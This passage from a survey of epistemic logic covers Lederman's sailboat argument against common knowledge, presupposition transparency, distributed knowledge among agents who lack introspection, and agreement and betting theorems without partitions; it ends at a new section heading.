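He assumes that subjects are about 80 percent accurate when they compare masts that differ by 3 percent. So if the mast looks r cm tall to one player, then for all that player knows, it looks 0.97r cm tall to the other. The hosts teach the players this publicly, so if the view were correct, the players would have common knowledge of it. Suppose the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman. For all he knows, it looks 291 cm tall to Columba. He knows that if it does, then for all she knows, it looks about 282 cm tall to him. After 37 such steps, the apparent height is about 97 cm. A mast that looks r cm tall to someone may, for all that person knows, be r cm tall, so one more step leads from the apparent height to the actual height. The players therefore lack the 38th layer of mutual knowledge that the mast is taller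 than 100 cm.

The argument does not assume that either player lacks introspection, as a simplified model shows. Let a world (r, c) specify how tall the mast looks to Roman and to Columba, in whole centimetres from 0 to 400, where r and c never differ by more than 1. Each player knows only his or her own number and what follows from it. At (300, 300) Roman leaves open (300, 299), (300, 300) and (300, 301). At (300, 299) Columba leaves open (298, 299), (299, 299) and (300, 299). Each player's possibility sets form a partition, so both satisfy S5, yet a chain of such possibilities connects any two worlds in the model. Lederman constructs a more detailed model in which the players satisfy S4.2, and notes that one can do the same with S5. Philosophers such as Stalnaker and Greco, who think that knowing p is closely tied to knowing that one knows p, need not think that one person's knowledge is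 similarly tied to another's.

Lederman extends the argument to facts that do not seem to be a matter of degree. By varying width and curvature as well as height, he reaches a world where the boat looks like canvas hanging from a pole. He also imagines Roman looking slightly greyer and squatter to Columba at each step, until he looks like a rock. Rocks know nothing, so at some layer the players do not mutually know that Roman knows anything, and from there on they have no mutual knowledge at all. Lederman grants that these arguments need demanding premises about what is public and don't prove that people never have common knowledge, but he thinks they give good reason to explore that hypothesis.

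### Replies to Lederman

One way to resist the argument is to deny that each player must leave open that the mast looks slightly different to the other. Daniel Immerman argues that it is common for something to look a certain way to one person and for her to know that it does not look slightly different to the other. A single gap in the chain is enough to block the argument. Suppose the players in the simplified model knew that the mast could never look at least 200 cm tall to one of them and less than 200 cm tall to the other. Then the event that it looks at least 200 cm tall to both would be self-evident, and they could have common knowledge that it is taller than 100 cm.

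It is harder to explain why the gap should come at 200 rather than 199. Lederman's argument works for any fixed percentage, however small, so making the players' eyesight more alike only adds steps to the argument. Immerman's reply is more convincing for something like the face of a playing card, where a slight difference in appearance might not affect what either person can know. Whether enough of these cases withstand Lederman's gradual distortions of shape and colour depends on how precisely one person can know another's experience.

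Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, accept that the players lack common knowledge in the iterated sense, and analyse publicity differently. They use David Lewis's account from 1969, in Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden's formulation, which replaces knowledge with reasons to believe. On this account, p is common knowledge in a group if there is a state of affairs A, such as the players' unobstructed view of the stage and of each other, that meets four conditions:

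- If A holds, every member has reason to believe that A holds.
- Anyone with reason to believe that A holds has reason to believe that the others do too.
- Anyone with reason to believe that A holds has reason to believe p.
- The members share standards of reasoning.

These conditions give everyone reason to believe p, reason to believe that everyone has reason to believe p, and so on. The zigzag does not prevent this, because Roman can have reason to believe that the mast is 300 cm tall without ruling out that it is 291. He has reason to believe that if it were 291 cm tall, Columba would have reason to believe that its height was near 291. But he has no reason to believe that it is 291, so he cannot infer the consequent.

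This separates publicity from Lederman's conclusion, but it requires a fairly undemanding notion of reasons. Lederman holds that his premises remain plausible when "justifiedly believes" replaces "knows". If having reason to believe something means having enough reason to be justified in believing it, then Roman has reason to believe that the mast does not look 291 cm tall to Columba only if his eyesight justifies that belief, and Lederman denies that it does. Bozdag and Roy must therefore mean a weaker kind of reason, which can favour one height even though others remain possible.

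Lederman thinks that people can coordinate without common knowledge, in which case its absence would matter less. Roman should press if he knows that Columba will, and he can know this from experience, because people tend to do their part when an outcome is obviously best for everyone. If the explanation needs layers of knowledge about other people, four may be enough, and the sailboat argument does not cast doubt on the first 36. Lederman also suggests that people often skip this reasoning and respond directly to observable signs, such as glances from the mast to each other's eyes and back.

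### Shared presuppositions

Thomason observes that Lederman concentrates on practical decisions rather than on the common ground of conversation, where Stalnaker relies on common belief. In Stalnaker's theory, speakers presuppose what they take for granted as shared background, which in simple conversations is what they believe to be common belief. The context set consists of the worlds compatible with the shared presuppositions, and an accepted assertion removes the worlds where it is false. For this to work, a speaker should assert the same proposition at every world in the context set.

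Suppose the participants know that one person is in a room, but not whether it is Bill or Ben. Someone says, "He is on fire." At some worlds in the context set this is a claim about Bill, and at others about Ben. According to Stalnaker, the hearers reinterpret it as the claim that whoever is in the room is on fire, which is the same proposition at every world.

John Hawthorne and Ofra Magidor objected in 2009 that this method fails if people can presuppose something without presupposing that they do. Suppose the participants presuppose that Bill is in the room, but their presuppositions leave open the possibility that they don't presuppose this. In the actual world, they have no need to reinterpret the speaker, who asserts that Bill is on fire. But at some world in the context set they do not presuppose that Bill is in the room, and there they reinterpret her. The speaker then asserts different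 propositions at different worlds, although nobody has noticed a problem.

To show that such cases exist, Hawthorne and Magidor adapt the tree argument. *Context, Content, and Epistemic Transparency* (Almotahari and Glick 2010) sets it out as follows. Careful observers judge a tree's height by eye from a distance. They presuppose that if the tree is n cm tall, they do not presuppose that it is less than n+1 cm tall. Suppose they presuppose that it is less than 301 cm tall. If presupposition is transparent, they also presuppose that they presuppose this, so they must presuppose that the tree is not 300 cm tall, and hence that it is less than 300 cm tall. Repeating the step leads them to presuppose that the tree has no height. Hawthorne and Magidor conclude that presupposition is not transparent.

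Almotahari and Glick reject the margin premise instead. They argue that a rational person may misjudge what her visual evidence rules out, and that avoiding such mistakes is part of being good at estimating tree heights, not part of being rational. They also find it hard to imagine a reflective listener who has reliable testimony that Bill is in the room but doesn't presuppose that she presupposes it. In his own reply, Stalnaker also held that the margin argument has a false premise and that giving up transparency has implausible consequences.

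If presupposing p means believing that p is common belief, transparency does not depend on anyone's introspection. When p is common belief, everyone believes that it is, and this holds at every reachable world. It is then also common belief that Alice believes that p is common belief. So if Alice believes that p is common belief, she also believes it is common belief that she believes this, which means she presupposes that she presupposes p. On this definition, the tree argument cannot show that transparency fails. Either the margin premise is false, or the observers presuppose nothing informative about the tree's height. The second option is nearly as damaging to Stalnaker's theory as a failure of transparency, since people evidently take rough heights for granted when they talk.

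Stalnaker also allows common ground to differ from common belief, because people accept things for the sake of a conversation. His example is a father who doesn't correct Alice when she asks of his baby daughter, "How old is he?" The definition of this kind of acceptance doesn't guarantee that it is transparent. But the margin premise is also less plausible for acceptance, because people can agree to treat a tree as 300 cm tall whatever height their eyesight supports.

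### Approximate common belief

Another response, studied by Dov Monderer and Dov Samet in 1989, is to replace certainty with high probability. An agent p-believes a claim, where p is now a number, if she gives it a probability above p. A claim is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on. To establish common p-belief, it is enough to find an event such that, whenever it occurs, everyone p-believes both that it has occurred and that the claim is true.

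Suppose that when the mast looks r cm tall to one of the sailboat players, that player gives probability 1/2 to it looking r cm tall to the other, and 1/4 each to r−1 and r+1. Let E be the event that the mast looks at least 200 cm tall to both players. Whenever E occurs, each player gives it probability at least 3/4, even if the mast looks exactly 200 cm tall to them. So if both players are also sure, whenever E occurs, that the mast is taller than 100 cm, they then have common 0.7-belief that it is.

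With a threshold of 0.75 or more, the common belief disappears. A player at the edge of the event no longer believes it strongly enough, so each layer requires the mast to look taller, until 300 cm is not enough. The threshold at which this happens also depends on how finely appearances vary. If the mast could look up to ten steps shorter or taller to the other player, with all 21 possibilities equally likely, someone at the edge would give the event a probability of only 11/21, and any threshold above that, about 0.52, would fail. Approximate common belief therefore helps when the chain has few steps or a player can be nearly sure that the other sees the same thing, but it helps little when differences in perception are small and evenly spread.

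Lederman also objects that probability above a threshold is not closed under conjunction, while the best formal arguments for the importance of common belief need this closure. Results that use common p-belief usually assume full common certainty about other things. For example, a 2012 paper by Nuh Aygun Dalkiran and colleagues, which links common p-belief to equilibrium in games, assumes common certainty of the payoffs, the players' prior probabilities and their rationality. It also assumes common certainty that each player is certain of the probabilities she assigns, which entails both positive and negative introspection for certainty.

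## Distributed knowledge among agents who lack introspection

Common knowledge has the same definition whatever the members' accessibility relations are like, but the standard definition of distributed knowledge is less robust. It intersects the members' relations, and if some members fail to notice their own ignorance, a careful listener can learn more from them than the intersection captures.

### Carol and Bob

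Crescenzi illustrates the problem with a two-person example adapted from Geanakoplos. Bob has the possibility sets of the two-state model, so at ω1 he knows the state and at ω2 he considers both states possible. Carol has full introspection but no information about the state.

| State | Bob | Carol | Intersection | What they can work out by talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ω1 | {ω1} | {ω1, ω2} | {ω1} | {ω1} |
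| ω2 | {ω1, ω2} | {ω1, ω2} | {ω1, ω2} | {ω2} |

Under the intersection definition, when the state is ω2, Bob and Carol cannot learn this. But if Bob shares everything he knows, Carol finds that he does not know {ω1}. She knows that he would know it if the state were ω1, so she concludes that the state is ω2 and can then tell Bob.

Carol learns this from a gap in Bob's knowledge. The intersection reflects only the states that each person rules out, and at ω2 Bob rules out none. If he had full introspection, he would have drawn Carol's conclusion himself. His possibility set at ω2 would then be {ω2}, and the intersection would give the right answer.

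Carol's inference works only if Bob reports different things at the two states. Crescenzi attributes Bob's lack of introspection to bounded rationality, meaning that he doesn't fully process his information. Fred, who has forgotten whom his wife is visiting, fits this description, since he would say that she was visiting her brother if she had named her brother. The professor who is certain that the seminar is on Thursday has the same possibility sets, with Thursday as ω1, but she says "Thursday" at both states. Her report wouldn't help Carol tell the states apart, and the intersection would be correct. Someone who mistakes a false certainty for knowledge can't share exactly what she knows, because she can't tell which of her certainties are knowledge.

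### Revising what the group has pooled

Crescenzi replaces the intersection with a model of conversation. The members talk honestly for as long as they like, and each shares her whole knowledge operator, the function K that takes an event A to the set of states at which she knows A. Listeners therefore learn both what she knows now and what she would have known at other states. Knowledge is factive, but it need not satisfy either introspection principle.

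A listener who pools these operators starts with every event that at least one member knows at each state. She can then extend this body of knowledge with three "revision operators":

- The distributive closure adds whatever follows from several known events taken together.
- The positive introspection operator concerns events that coincide with knowing something. If the states in A are exactly those at which she knows B, she comes to know A whenever it occurs.
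- The full introspection operator does this too, and also covers events that coincide with not knowing something.

In the example, Carol's pool is Bob's knowledge. The event that Bob does not know {ω1} is {ω2}, so the full introspection operator adds knowledge of {ω2} at ω2. The positive introspection operator adds nothing, because Bob already knows that he knows {ω1} whenever he knows it.

For a single relation P, the operators also have a simple effect on possibility sets. After positive introspection and closure, an agent at ω leaves ω′ open only if P(ω′) is a subset of P(ω). If P(ω′) contained a state she rules out at ω, she would know something at ω that she would not know at ω′, and she could rule out ω′ by noticing that she knows it. After full introspection and closure, she leaves ω′ open only if P(ω′) equals P(ω). Geanakoplos gave this method for correcting lapses of attention.

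All agents use the distributive closure. Agents with positive introspection also use the positive introspection operator, and agents with full introspection use the full introspection operator. Crescenzi finds seven kinds of listener, not just these three, because the order in which a listener reasons can affect her conclusions. In the table, P_i is member i's relation and I is the intersection of all the members' relations. The labels list the operators from left to right, with **d** for the distributive closure, + for positive introspection and ± for full introspection. An s means the listener reflects on each member's knowledge separately before pooling it.

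| Revision type | What the listener does | When she leaves ω′ open at ω |
|---|---|---|
| d | pools and closes | ω′ is in I(ω) |
| d+d | pools, closes, reflects, closes again | I(ω′) ⊆ I(ω) |
| +d | pools, reflects, closes | every member's set at ω contains some member's set at ω′ |
| +ds | reflects on each member's knowledge, pools, closes | P_i(ω′) ⊆ P_i(ω) for every member i |
| d±d | as d+d, with full introspection | I(ω′) = I(ω) |
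| ±d | as +d, with full introspection | the condition for +d holds from ω to ω′ and from ω′ to ω |
| ±ds | as +ds, with full introspection | P_i(ω′) = P_i(ω) for every member i |

### Why the order of inference matters

Crescenzi's main example has four states and three people. Call them Dana, Eli and Fay.

| State | Dana | Eli | Fay | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ω1 | {ω1, ω2} | {ω1} | {ω1} | {ω1} |
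| ω2 | {ω2} | {ω2} | {ω2, ω3, ω4} | {ω2} |
| ω3 | {ω3, ω4} | {ω2, ω3, ω4} | {ω2, ω3, ω4} | {ω3, ω4} |
| ω4 | {ω1, ω3, ω4} | {ω2, ω3, ω4} | {ω2, ω3, ω4} | {ω3, ω4} |

The intersection does not distinguish ω3 from ω4, but the three people's reports do. At ω3 Dana knows the event {ω3, ω4}. At ω4 nobody knows it, because Dana considers ω1 possible and the other two consider ω2 possible. A listener of type +d reflects on who knows the event before combining the reports. At ω3 she notices that someone knows it, which happens only at ω3, so she learns the state. At ω4 she would need negative introspection to notice that nobody knows it, so she considers both states possible. A listener of type ±d learns the state in either case.

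A listener of type d±d also has full introspection, but she combines the reports first. At ω4 Dana rules out ω2 and Eli rules out ω1, so together their reports imply {ω3, ω4}. Once the listener has drawn this conclusion, she knows {ω3, ω4} at both ω3 and ω4, so reflecting on her knowledge no longer separates the two states. If she had not known {ω3, ω4} at ω4, she could have inferred the state from that lack of knowledge.

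An ideal reasoner would remember who had told her what. Crescenzi does not take a position on which order is correct, but does rank the types. One type ranks at least as high as another if a listener of that type ends up knowing at least as much, whatever the members know initially. The lowest type is d and the highest is ±ds, the listener who applies full introspection to each member's knowledge separately. Some pairs, such as +d and d±d, are not comparable. With Dana, Eli and Fay, +d yields the state at ω3 but d±d does not, while with Carol and Bob, d±d yields the state at ω2 but +d does not.

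### One wise listener or two

In Crescenzi's model, all group members share everything they know in each round, and each then revises her knowledge according to her type. They repeat this until nobody learns anything new. Distributed knowledge is what someone in the group can know by the end. Crescenzi proves that it depends only on the members' initial knowledge and the join of their types, which is the lowest type at least as high as every member's.

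Often one member already has that type. The others can then report to her, and distributed knowledge is what she concludes after one round of reports. This fits the usual picture of it as what a "wise man" would know if everyone told him everything. For example, let Dana's type be d, Eli's d+d and Fay's d±d. Fay's type is the highest of the three, and after hearing the others she still considers both ω3 and ω4 possible at either state, so the group cannot tell these states apart.

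If Eli's type is instead +d, his type and Fay's are not comparable, so neither can reproduce all the other's inferences. At ω3 and ω4, Dana and Fay still cannot tell after one round which of the two states holds. Eli can tell at ω3 but not at ω4. He is now in Bob's position and Fay is in Carol's. In the second round he tells her what he has worked out, and if he doesn't know that the state is ω3, she infers that it is ω4. The group therefore learns which state holds in every case, although none of the three could have done so from the initial reports alone.

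Crescenzi shows that if no member's type equals the join, the group has exactly two highest types, one with positive introspection only and one with full introspection. Everyone reports to the members of these two types, who then share their conclusions with each other. Crescenzi calls this a wisdom-of-crowds effect because the group learns everything it would have learned from a member of a higher type, though it takes longer.

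This effect requires members with different levels of introspection, because types with the same level are always comparable. It also requires each person to reason in a fixed order. Fay needs Eli's help only because she doesn't go back and examine the original reports one by one. The two-stage case is therefore more plausible as a description of people with settled habits of reasoning than of what ideal reasoners could learn from one another.

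### When intersection is still right

The relation for distributed knowledge in Crescenzi's model is always contained in the intersection, and in three cases the two are the same.

If every member's initial relation is a partition, as is standard in economics and game theory, all seven types reach the same result, which is the intersection. The intersection is also correct if no member uses either introspection operator, because the members then only combine what they hear.

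In the third case, the group's initial relations are all transitive and no agent has full introspection. If P_i is transitive and ω′ is in P_i(ω), then P_i(ω′) is a subset of P_i(ω). Every state in the intersection therefore meets the condition for +ds, the most demanding of the positive types, so reflection removes none of them.

If the initial relations are transitive and some member has full introspection, all three fully introspective types of distributed knowledge agree. Two states belong to the same cell exactly when the intersection gives them the same possibility set. A modeller who accepts S4 can therefore intersect the relations, group the states this way, and ignore the order of inference. In the four-state example, the order matters because Dana lacks positive introspection. At ω4 she considers ω1 possible, and at ω1 she would consider ω2 possible, but at ω4 she rules out ω2.

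The replacement gives implausible results if introspection fails because of margins for error. Suppose two people judge the height of the same tree in the chain model, and one of them uses the positive introspection operator. If the height is 50, she works out exactly that, as she would by Geanakoplos's method, because they would leave 48 open if it were 49 and 52 open if it were 51.

This reasoning requires an exact report of where each person's knowledge ends. Mr Magoo cannot give one, because he knows that the height is between 49 and 51 without knowing that he knows it. Crescenzi's operators suit people who have not thought through information they possess. When introspection fails because people cannot discriminate finely enough, the intersection better models what they could learn by pooling their information.

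### Which properties intersection preserves

When distributed knowledge is defined by the intersection of the members' accessibility relations, the intersection is reflexive, transitive, symmetric or Euclidean if every member's relation is. Each of these properties requires a certain link, either unconditionally or whenever certain other links are present. If the intersection contains those other links, so does every member's relation. Every member's relation then also contains the required link, and so does the intersection. So if every member's knowledge satisfies KT, the group's distributed knowledge does too, and the same holds for KTB, S4 and S5.

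Intersecting the agents' accessibility relations, as distributed knowledge does, does not always preserve convergence. Convergence requires that any two worlds accessible from the same world both have access to some common world, and that common world can differ between agents. There is a counterexample with five worlds, each accessible from itself, and two agents whose relations satisfy S4.2.

| World | a's possibility set | b's possibility set | Intersection |
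|---|---|---|---|
| w | {w, x, y, z1} | {w, x, y, z2} | {w, x, y} |
| x | {x, z1} | {x, z2} | {x} |
| y | {y, z1} | {y, z2} | {y} |
| z1 | {z1} | {z1} | {z1} |
| z2 | {z2} | {z2} | {z2} |

For agent a, world z1 is accessible from both x and y, and for agent b, z2 is accessible from both. In the intersection of their accessibility relations, x and y are both accessible from w, but no world is accessible from both x and y. Distributed knowledge therefore satisfies S4 but not S4.2.

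Convergence matters because it keeps belief consistent when we define believing p as leaving open that one knows p. At w, a believes that the world is z1, and b believes that it is z2. But a knows that it is not z2, and b knows that it is not z1, so pooling their knowledge eliminates both worlds. The group still leaves open x, where it would know that the world is x, and y, where it would know that the world is y. By the same definition, it believes both, so its beliefs are inconsistent.

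Crescenzi's replacement changes this only if some member has full introspection. The intersection gives w, x and y different possibility sets, so that member would tell them apart and learn the actual world. But she would need agent a to report what a knows at w, as distinct from what a is certain of, and a cannot do this for the same reason that the professor cannot.

Pooled beliefs can similarly violate the requirement that beliefs be consistent (axiom D). On Tuesday, the professor's beliefs allow only a Thursday seminar and her colleague's allow only a Tuesday one. The intersection of their belief relations leaves no world, so the pair would "believe" everything. Intersecting relations is therefore a poor definition of pooled belief whenever members can contradict one another.

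### Information that members cannot express

Even in partition models, intersection can overstate what people could learn by talking. In *Group Knowledge Isn't Always Distributed*, van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer define the principle of full communication, which says that any sentence the group knows should follow from sentences that individual members know. They give a six-world S5 model that violates the principle and report Mark Ryan's observation that four of these worlds are enough.

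The four-world version has the structure of the coin box, where Alice knows which side of the penny is up and Charles knows whether the penny and the quarter match. If both coins show heads, then by the standard definition Alice and Charles have distributed knowledge that the quarter shows heads.

Now suppose that Alice and Charles can express that the quarter shows heads, what each of them knows, and what they know as a group, but cannot mention the penny. Turning the penny over at every world would swap HH with TH and HT with TT. The quarter would stay the same, Alice's cells would swap with each other, and so would Charles's. Therefore, no sentence in their language can distinguish HH from TH or HT from TT.

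At HH Alice knows the sentences that are true at both HH and HT, and Charles knows those that are true at both HH and TT. They know the same sentences, because the same sentences are true at HT and TT. Neither knows that the quarter shows heads, and neither can tell the other anything new.

The gap disappears if the model is finite and any two worlds differ on at least one sentence. Van der Hoek and colleagues call such models distinguishing. In a finite distinguishing model, for every set of worlds there is a sentence true at exactly those worlds. Each member can therefore tell Alice which of the worlds she leaves open they can rule out, leaving only the worlds in the intersection. In the coin box, Alice and Charles need only a sentence about the penny.

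Economists avoid this problem by treating knowledge as knowledge of events, which need not have descriptions. Crescenzi does the same, and so assumes that people can communicate anything they can know. Logicians who drop this assumption have to decide which sentences agents can share. *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (2025) compares several definitions based on sharing sentences. In one of its models, everything that two agents can contribute is true at every world, so a sentence is distributed knowledge between them only if one of them already knew it.

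Another problem with sharing sentences one at a time is that the order can matter. Baltag and Smets (2020) point out in *Learning What Others Know* that an early announcement may leave members unable to express something they could express before. They therefore model a single act of sharing everything, such as giving someone access to a database.

This also makes it easier to represent outsiders. In one of their examples, a shares a secret number with b, and c knows that she did but not what the number is. For c, this is not equivalent to any finite list of possible announcements, since a could have announced any number. Their logic assumes S5, so nobody's database has gaps from which a reader could learn more than its owner knows. By contrast, if Carol read Bob's database at ω2, she could infer the state from the missing entry for {ω1}, and the intersection would understate what she learned.

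### Knowing that one's group knows more

For groups G and H, let P_G(w) and P_H(w) be the intersections of their members' possibility sets at world w. G knows at least as much as H at w if P_G(w) is a subset of P_H(w). Baltag and Smets prove in *Comparing Knowledge* that in S5 models, whenever G knows at least as much as H, G has distributed knowledge that it does. They call this principle Known Superiority.

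To prove it, suppose that P_G(s) is a subset of P_H(s), and take any world v in P_G(s). We need to show that P_G(v) is a subset of P_H(v). Let u be any world in P_G(v). By transitivity u is in P_G(s), so both v and u are in P_H(s). Since H's relation is Euclidean, u is in P_H(v). Because u and v were arbitrary, G knows at least as much as H at every world that G leaves open at s.

The proof uses positive introspection for G and negative introspection for H, and both are necessary. At ω2 Carol and Bob have the same possibility set, so Carol knows at least as much as Bob. But she considers ω1 possible, where Bob would know more than she does, so she does not know that she knows at least as much as Bob. The principle fails because Bob lacks negative introspection, even though Carol has full introspection.

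In a model with three worlds, an observer's possibility sets at worlds 1, 2 and 3 are {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3}. Her colleague has full introspection, with cells {1, 2} and {3}. At world 1 they know the same things. But the observer considers world 2 possible, and there her colleague would know that the actual world is not 3 but she would not. Because she lacks positive introspection, she doesn't know that she knows at least as much as her colleague.

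Baltag and Smets refute the principle for S4 with a version of the coin box in which b knows strictly more than a.

| World | a's possibility set | b's possibility set | Who knows more |
|---|---|---|---|
| s (HH) | {s, t, u, v} | {s, u, v} | b |
| t (TT) | {t} | {t} | neither |
| u (TH) | {u} | {u, v} | a |
| v (HT) | {v} | {v} | neither |

At s, b can rule out that both coins show tails and a cannot, so b knows more than a. But b considers u possible, where a would know the state of the box and b would not, so b does not know that he knows more than a.

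Even in S5, a group can know less than another without realising it. Suppose Alice and Charles learn publicly that the two coins do not both show tails, which leaves HH, HT and TH. At TH Alice sees that the penny shows tails, so she knows the state, while Charles knows only that the coins differ. Alice knows more than Charles does, and she knows that she does. But Charles cannot rule out HT, where Alice would not know the state either, so he does not know that she knows more.

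At HT neither Alice nor Charles knows everything the other knows, and neither of them is aware of this. Alice considers HH possible, where Charles would know the state, and Charles considers TH possible, where Alice would know it. By contrast, if two S5 agents know exactly the same things, that fact is common knowledge between them. The example of Carol and Bob at ω2 shows that this can fail even if only one of the two agents lacks negative introspection.

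If H knows that G knows at least as much as H does, then G knows this too, even without introspection. By factivity, what H knows is true, so G knows everything H knows, including this. If H and G are individuals with positive introspection, this is even common knowledge between them. Suppose c knows that b knows at least as much as she does. By positive introspection, c knows that she knows this, and b knows that she knows it because he knows everything she knows. The event that c knows it is therefore self-evident to both of them.

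## Agreement and betting without partitions

An agent's possibility set does not show how likely she thinks each world in it is, so we also need probabilities to compare agents' opinions or predict which bets they will accept. The usual approach is to assume a common prior, meaning that every agent starts with the same assignment of probabilities to worlds. Each agent then updates on her information, so at world w her probability for an event E is the prior probability of E given P_a(w).

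### Why partitions rule out public disagreement

In 1976 Aumann proved that two people with the same prior cannot "agree to disagree". If their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. The two may have very different evidence, and they may disagree as long as the disagreement is not common knowledge.

Bonanno and Nehring (1997), in *Agreeing to Disagree: A Survey*, illustrate the theorem with two scientists who agree that one of seven laws of nature is true and give a proposition E probability 3/4. Each performs a different experiment. Afterwards one gives E probability 6/7 and the other 5/7, and they email each other only these numbers. Each can then rule out one law, because under that law the other would have reported a different number. Their new probabilities are 7/9 and 15/17. The second scientist learns more from the first's 7/9 and also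 arrives at 7/9. They now agree, but they have moved slightly further from the truth, because E is false.

To prove the theorem, suppose it is common knowledge at w that Ivy's probability for E is q and Max's is r. Let F be the set of worlds reachable from w. Ivy's probability is q at every world in F. Since no link leads out of F, it consists of whole cells of her partition. In each such cell C,

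pr(E ∩ C) = q · pr(C).

Adding these equations over all her cells in F gives pr(E ∩ F) = q · pr(F), so q is the prior probability of E given F. By the same reasoning for Max, r is also this probability, so q = r. The proof uses partitions when it adds the equations, since each world in F lies in exactly one of Ivy's cells and so is counted exactly once.

Bonanno and Nehring trace a related theorem about bets to Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey and to James Sebenius and Geanakoplos. If two people share a prior and care only about their expected winnings, it cannot be common knowledge that both expect to gain from a bet between them. If Ivy expected to gain in each of her cells in F, she would gain on average over F. The same is true of Max, but they cannot both gain on average because whatever one wins, the other loses. This proof works by summing inequalities, whereas the proof of agreement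 sums equations, and the difference matters once possibility sets overlap.

### Agreement without negative introspection

Suppose two reports are due, and everyone knows that at least one will be good. In state a only the first is good, in state b both are, and in state c only the second is. The prior probabilities are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. Ivy takes in good reports and ignores bad ones, like an agent in one of Geanakoplos's examples. Max hears nothing, so he always considers all three states possible. He offers Ivy a bet in which she wins 1 if both reports are good and loses 1 otherwise.

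| State | Ivy's possibility set | Her probability for b | Her expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | {a, b} | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| b | {b} | 1 | 1 |
| c | {b, c} | 3/5 | 1/5 |

Ivy's knowledge satisfies factivity and positive introspection, but not negative introspection. At state a she does not know that both reports are good, but she considers state b possible, where she would know it. She accepts the bet at every state and loses 4/7 − 3/7 = 1/7 on average. Max expects to gain 1/7, so he takes the other side. Both want the bet at every state, so it is common knowledge that both expect to gain.

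Agreement survives in the same model. Suppose Ivy gives some event E the same probability q at all three states. Then

- pr(E ∩ {a, b}) = q · 5/7,
- pr(E ∩ {b, c}) = q · 5/7,
- pr(E ∩ {b}) = q · 3/7.

Adding the first two equations counts b twice, so we subtract the third and get pr(E) = q, which is also Max's probability. The same argument fails for the bet, because subtracting an inequality reverses it. Weighted by the prior, Ivy's expected gains in the three sets are 1/7, 1/7 and 3/7. All three are positive, but the sum of the first two minus the third is −1/7, so she loses 1/7 on average.

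Samet (1990), in *Ignoring Ignorance and Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that agreement holds whenever knowledge satisfies factivity and positive introspection. For finite models the idea is to group the states at which Ivy has the same possibility set, as in Geanakoplos's method for correcting lapses of attention. Suppose her probability for E is q throughout the common knowledge event F. By positive introspection, a smallest possibility set inside F is itself one of these groups, so E has probability q there. A larger possibility set consists of its own group and the groups of the smaller sets inside it. E has probability q in the whole set and in each of the groups of the smaller sets, so by subtraction it also has probability q in the set's own group. The groups partition F, so q is the prior probability of E given F. Therefore, if Ivy's opinion is common knowledge, noticing everything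 she has overlooked would not change it.

For infinite models, Samet adds the assumption that everything an agent knows at a state follows from finitely many propositions she knows there. He later showed that some such restriction is necessary by giving an infinite model in which agreement fails.

He also gives a reason to expect knowledge to satisfy positive but not negative introspection. Suppose there is a limit to how complex a proposition an agent can know. If p is beyond that limit, she does not know p. The proposition that she does not know p is at least as complex as p, so she cannot know that either. Positive introspection can still hold if "she knows that she knows p" is no more complex than "she knows p".

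Samet's theorem applies to people who form their opinions from what they know, and it can fail if they form them from what they are certain of. At every state, b is compatible with what Ivy knows, so on Stalnaker's definition of belief she is always certain of b. If she formed her opinions from that certainty, she would always give b probability 1 and Max would always give it 3/7, and this would be common knowledge. The theorem also holds without factivity, but only if the prior gives probability 0 to every state where someone is mistaken. That condition fails here because Ivy would be mistaken at a and c, which have a total probability of 4/7.

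### Agreement without positive introspection

Suppose there are three equally likely states, h, 1 and 2, and Ivy's possibility sets are P(h) = {h, 1}, P(1) = {1, h} and P(2) = {2, h}. At 2 she knows that the state is not 1, but she considers h possible, and at h she would not know this. Positive introspection therefore fails.

At every state, Ivy considers only h and one other state possible, so she always gives h probability 1/2. Max, who knows nothing about the state, always gives h probability 1/3. Both probabilities are common knowledge, and they differ. Here, no weighting of Ivy's sets counts every state exactly once. State 1 belongs only to {h, 1} and state 2 only to {2, h}, so each set must have weight 1, and then h counts twice.

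A bet can exploit the disagreement. If Ivy wins 6 at h and loses 5 otherwise, then at every state she expects to gain 1/2, but on average she loses 4/3.

Ding, Holliday and Zhang (2019), in *When Do Introspection Axioms Matter for Multi-Agent Epistemic Reasoning?*, mention the agreement theorem as a case where introspection matters to reasoning about several agents, since the theorem fails without positive introspection. The theorem does not hold in general without that assumption, but some models that lack it still guarantee agreement.

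### Geanakoplos's conditions

Geanakoplos found the exact conditions that possibility sets must meet for each theorem to hold without partitions. The conditions refer to self-evident events, which are events an agent knows whenever they occur.

An agent's possibility sets are *balanced* if, for every self-evident event, we can assign weights to the sets inside it so that, for each state in the event, the weights of the sets containing that state add up to 1. They are *positively balanced* if we can do this without negative weights. They are *nested* if, whenever two of them overlap, one contains the other. Partitions meet all three conditions. Given factivity, positive introspection implies that the sets are balanced, and nestedness implies that they are positively balanced.

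| Result | Condition on each agent, besides factivity | States a, b, c | States h, 1, 2 | Geanakoplos's two-state model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people whose opinions are common knowledge agree | balanced | guaranteed | can fail | guaranteed |
| it is never common knowledge that people are betting | positively balanced | can fail | can fail | guaranteed |
| people never bet in equilibrium | positive introspection and nested | can fail | can fail | guaranteed |

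The conditions are exact in the sense that if an agent violates one, we can choose payoffs, probabilities and opponents who have partitions so that the corresponding result fails. The results about betting assume that no bet can benefit everyone on average.

In an equilibrium, each person's plan is a best response to the others' plans, given what she thinks possible. People can bet in equilibrium even when it is not common knowledge that they are betting. Suppose x, y and z are equally likely, and Ivy's possibility set is {y, z} at y and {x, y, z} at the other two states. Max offers her a bet that pays her 3 at z and costs her 2 at x or y. At y she expects to gain 1/2, so she accepts. At x and z she would expect to lose 1/3 if she accepted, so she declines. She therefore bets only at y, where she loses 2, and Max can offer the bet at every state without risking a loss. At y she considers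 z possible, and she would decline at z, so she does not know that she is accepting, and their betting is not common knowledge.

The chain model of tree heights shows that agreement can survive the loss of positive introspection. The only non-empty self-evident event there is the whole chain, from 0 to 100. The agent's possibility sets at 0, 3, 6, ..., 99 are {0, 1}, {2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7}, ..., {98, 99, 100}. These sets cover the chain without overlapping, so giving each of them weight 1 and every other possibility set weight 0 shows that the agent's possibility sets are positively balanced. Two people who judge heights in this way therefore cannot have common knowledge that they disagree about the probability of an event or that they are betting.

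### When information does harm

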